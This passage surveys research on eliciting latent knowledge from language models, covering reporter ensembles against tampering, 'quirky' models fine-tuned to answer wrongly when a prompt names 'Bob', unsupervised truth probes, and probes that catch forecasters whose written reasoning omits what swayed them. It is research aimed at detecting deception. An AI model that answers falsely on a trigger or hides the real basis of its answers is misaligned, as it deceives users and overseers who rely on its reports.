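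For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting any plan if even one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and fails later has probably failed by answering as a person would, so a warning that no person would have given deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees. This method needs only one reporter to detect each problem. A few people suggested keeping the reporters that agree instead, but if training favours simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators that agree with one another.

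## Experiments on recovering what a model knows

Researchers can build a small version of the vault problem by teaching a language model to give false answers in situations they choose. Because they know all the right answers, they can train a probe on some of the questions and use the rest to test whether the probe follows the truth, the model's output or something else.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

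In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on questions that mentioned a character called Alice or Bob. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, the model judged whether a proposed sum was right, and Bob accepted the true sum with its first digit raised by one. For 23 + 45, Alice would accept 68 and Bob 78. In another dataset, Bob placed a city in the northern hemisphere if it was in the eastern one. Mallen and colleagues made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

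They then trained linear probes to predict the right answer. In the hardest test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty depended on features such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. On the training questions, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either one. On Bob's questions the two often differ.

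Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that had learned Bob's answers from the last layer set the floor, scoring 0.53 against the truth. A probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, scoring 0.87 on her hard questions. As in Garg's measure, a probe's result is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it recovers.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. It scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues trained and tested it on questions of every difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap.

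Probes on middle layers usually predicted the truth on Bob's questions, while some probes on later layers switched to predicting the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe's lead over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. An auditor can apply this rule using only questions like those in the training data.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied it to Alice's prompts, where it too failed to match the model's output. The activations seem to contain something close to both answers whichever name appears, and the training labels determine which one the probe returns. A probe that recovers the true answer therefore doesn't show that the model treats that answer as its own and Bob's as a pretence.

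### How much a linear probe could add

These results rule out a probe that simply predicts the output. They also give evidence against a probe that works out the truth itself, though its strength depends on the dataset and is greatest for the arithmetic questions. Even if the activations contained the difference between the true sum and the proposed one, a linear probe could tell whether this difference was above some threshold, but not whether it was exactly zero, because wrong results lie on both sides of zero. The best method still recovered 81% of the gap on addition and 88% on multiplication, so the model had probably checked the results itself.

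The method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, but that result is easier to explain without assuming that the model worked out the answers. If the activations identify a city's country, a probe can learn a weight for each country from large cities and use those weights to classify small cities by hemisphere. The method also recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of product reviews, which a classifier can often judge by counting words. Mallen and colleagues compared their probes with probes whose weights were random. This baseline shows how often a direction separates true from false by luck, but not how well a classifier would do with the text alone.

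Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the models used the directions that the probes found. They reflected the activations along a probe's direction, which turns a high score into a low one, and ran the remaining layers on the result. Reflecting along the direction between the average activations for true and false cases changed the output more than reflecting along the directions found by logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes' scores matched the truth best. They suggest that the later layers may not process altered activations well, so the test may understate how much the models use these directions.

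A second method records the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question whose scores look unusual, without decoding an answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector could in principle respond to the name "Bob" instead of the false answers. However, it did worst on the datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, even though those prompts also contained the name.

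The experiment doesn't test one case that worries Christiano and colleagues. A quirky model has a truthful mode, which the probe learns from. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead always use a process that doesn't track the truth but happens to agree with it wherever people can check. Such a model would have no truthful mode for the probe to learn from.

### Searching for truth without labels

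A probe learns a task from its labels, so one way to stop it learning the task is to take the labels away. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this with a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and save the activations for both.
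2. Subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes the difference that comes only from the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0.25.

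Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS divides the questions into two groups without identifying which group's answer is "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, but didn't use it for these figures.

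They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after, so the probe was not just predicting the model's output.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking a property other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it.

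"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (Farquhar et al., 2023) shows that training a probe without labels sometimes finds a feature other than what the model knows. The experiment asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, with "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler unsupervised methods, applied to the model's activations, fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" well. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

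The probe read out something the network had computed, though not the network's view of the review. CCS answers "Yes" when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, and both versions of a prompt end in the same random word. If the word only added a fixed vector to the activations, it would shift both versions' scores equally and could not affect the answer. The activations must therefore contain a combination of the word and the proposed answer, which, like the product in the two-bit example, a linear probe can read but not compute.

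In a more realistic test of distraction, Farquhar and colleagues told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another experiment, every prompt contained the same general description of Alice's views, which mattered only for questions about companies. On those questions, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her view, while most probes did fairly well on the other questions. A model that simulates a person's beliefs may represent them in much the same way as its own. Farquhar and colleagues expect this confusion to persist in better unsupervised methods.

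*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives the same explanation: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired prompts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge. The problem appears in the quirky models, where CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all questions. In theory, the main advantage of a method that needs no labels is that it can use every question.

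### When a decoded state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy**: the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence**: they fit together logically and stay the same when someone rephrases the question.
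- **Uniformity**: one method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use**: the model relies on the representation to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single requirement is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained accurate probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Coherence is too easy to satisfy. The answers to "Do most Westerners believe this?" are roughly as consistent as the answers to "Is this true?"

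The table shows how far three studies tested each requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the third study, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, as an example of testing use.

| Study | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | Negation, as the training goal | Moved probes between unrelated tasks | No intervention |
| Mallen and colleagues | Yes | Negation, in some of the probes | From easy to hard and Alice to Bob, one dataset at a time | Reflected activations; fairly small effect in middle layers |
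| Marks and Tegmark | Yes | Negations and combined statements | Direction differed between closely related kinds of statement | Switched the direction and measured true-or-false answers |

Only the last requirement bears directly on whether a probe reads or computes. A decoder that worked out the truth perfectly by itself would be accurate, coherent and uniform. The accuracy requirement even favours such a decoder, because one that faithfully read the model's beliefs would reproduce the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and expect to look for false ones later.

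Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds is also harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers edit the activations to change a subject from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". But a model could use a true belief either to inform or to deceive, so it isn't obvious how its output should change when the belief is edited.

### Probes on forecasters

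Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed models that predict real events from news articles and state how confident they are. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. They trained the probe to predict whether the model's forecast would turn out to be right, using the outcomes of past questions as labels. The model didn't know these outcomes when it made its forecasts.

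The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Forecasts that the model rated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it rated at 75% came true 44%. The average gap between confidence and the share of correct forecasts was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. But the two were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.758 for the stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe.

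This pattern doesn't require hidden knowledge. Anyone with the outcome labels could replace every 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44%, which would improve calibration without changing the ranking. For forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues didn't compare the probe with stated confidence corrected in this way, but they did for mathematics problems. On a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected confidence had a smaller calibration gap than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

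The probe did rank answers better in some experiments. On the mathematics problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the same model, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. On forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, a different model, it reached 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The lead remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed responses that included a probability partway through the reasoning. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left a lead of only 0.055, which could be due to chance.

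A probe that ranks forecasts better than the model's own confidence does may still be computing something the model did not. Eternis-Forecaster was right about 90% of the time when the articles contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Suppose the articles contain the answer for a tenth of the questions, which is close to the rate in the test data, and the model gives the same confidence every time. The model's AUROC is then 0.5. A probe that detects only whether the articles contain the answer reaches 0.62, because they do for a quarter of the right forecasts and fewer than 2% of the wrong ones. The model may have represented that an article settled the question without linking this to its chance of being right, a link the probe learned from the outcome labels.

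A classifier trained on the same labels, but given only the prompt and written reasoning, would show how much of the ranking comes from clues like this. Sarfati and colleagues instead used shuffled labels and the length of the reasoning as controls. Shuffled labels can expose a faulty procedure, and length is only one of many such clues.

They also describe the probe as a lie detector. They removed one article at a time from the prompt and measured how much the stated probability, the written reasoning and the probe's score changed. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five points, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107, so it detected an influence that the reasoning didn't mention. But a classifier that saw only the prompt might also have changed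 its estimate, because the prompt had lost an article.

Their evidence that the model settles on a forecast early doesn't depend on a trained decoder. They made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer at once by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. On 67% of test questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. A probe couldn't have supplied the answer, but the test shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop, not that it had already decided.

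### The branch the model did not choose

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model represents the consequences of an option it rejects. Each prompt described a small graph of states connected by rules. Actions A and B led into different branches that ended in rewards, and the model had to answer with only "A" or "B". Sion used Gemma-4-31B, which chose the better action in all 60 two-step problems and 48 of 60 four-step ones. One smaller model and two of similar size did too badly for probes of their planning to be informative.

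The probe had to identify a state on the branch the model hadn't chosen, using the activations just before the answer. Sion's original target was the final state of that branch. In a check of 300 trial problems, this was always the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could find it without following any path. Sion replaced it with the second state along the branch.

To guard against other shortcuts, Sion fixed the method in advance, used the test data only once and compared the probe with several baselines. One baseline used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice. The probe had to identify the right state among six candidates in both of two related problems. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while the text baseline succeeded in 19.5%. Random guessing would succeed in about 2.8%.

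The failure didn't show that the information was missing, because the probe couldn't even identify states printed in the prompt. The probe represented each candidate by the model's fixed input vectors for its label, which don't depend on the graph. When Sion instead used the model's activations where each label appeared, a new probe got up to 69% of the pairs right.

The probe could have succeeded by elimination. Only two states were possible at the second step, one on each branch, so recognising the state on the chosen branch was enough to identify the other. Sion built a decoder that worked this way, and it scored 81.8% on pairs where the probe scored 68.8%. The probe's accuracy therefore couldn't show whether it represented the rejected branch.

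Sion then designed pairs of problems that prevent a decoder from finding the answer by elimination. The rejected branch now had two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second problem in each pair swapped them. The model's choice and the list of candidates stayed the same. The rules that differed came after the candidates in the prompt, so the candidates' activations were identical in both problems. A decoder that used only the choice and those activations would have to give the same answer to both problems, so it could be right at most half the time. To do better, it would need information from the activations just before the answer.

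The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance. It passed two checks on states along the chosen branch, scoring 88.6% and 75.6%, so it could find this kind of information when it was there. Sion concludes that the probe didn't detect the rejected branch, not that the model has no representation of it. If the true accuracy were 52%, a new test with about 600 groups of problems would have about a 35% chance of detecting the difference from chance.

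When the differing rules came before the candidates, the probe was right 70.3% of the time. A decoder that used only the candidates' activations scored 44.5%, so the probe needed the activations just before the answer as well. But the probe scores each candidate by multiplying entries of one vector by entries of the other, so it could have connected the two itself even if the model had not.
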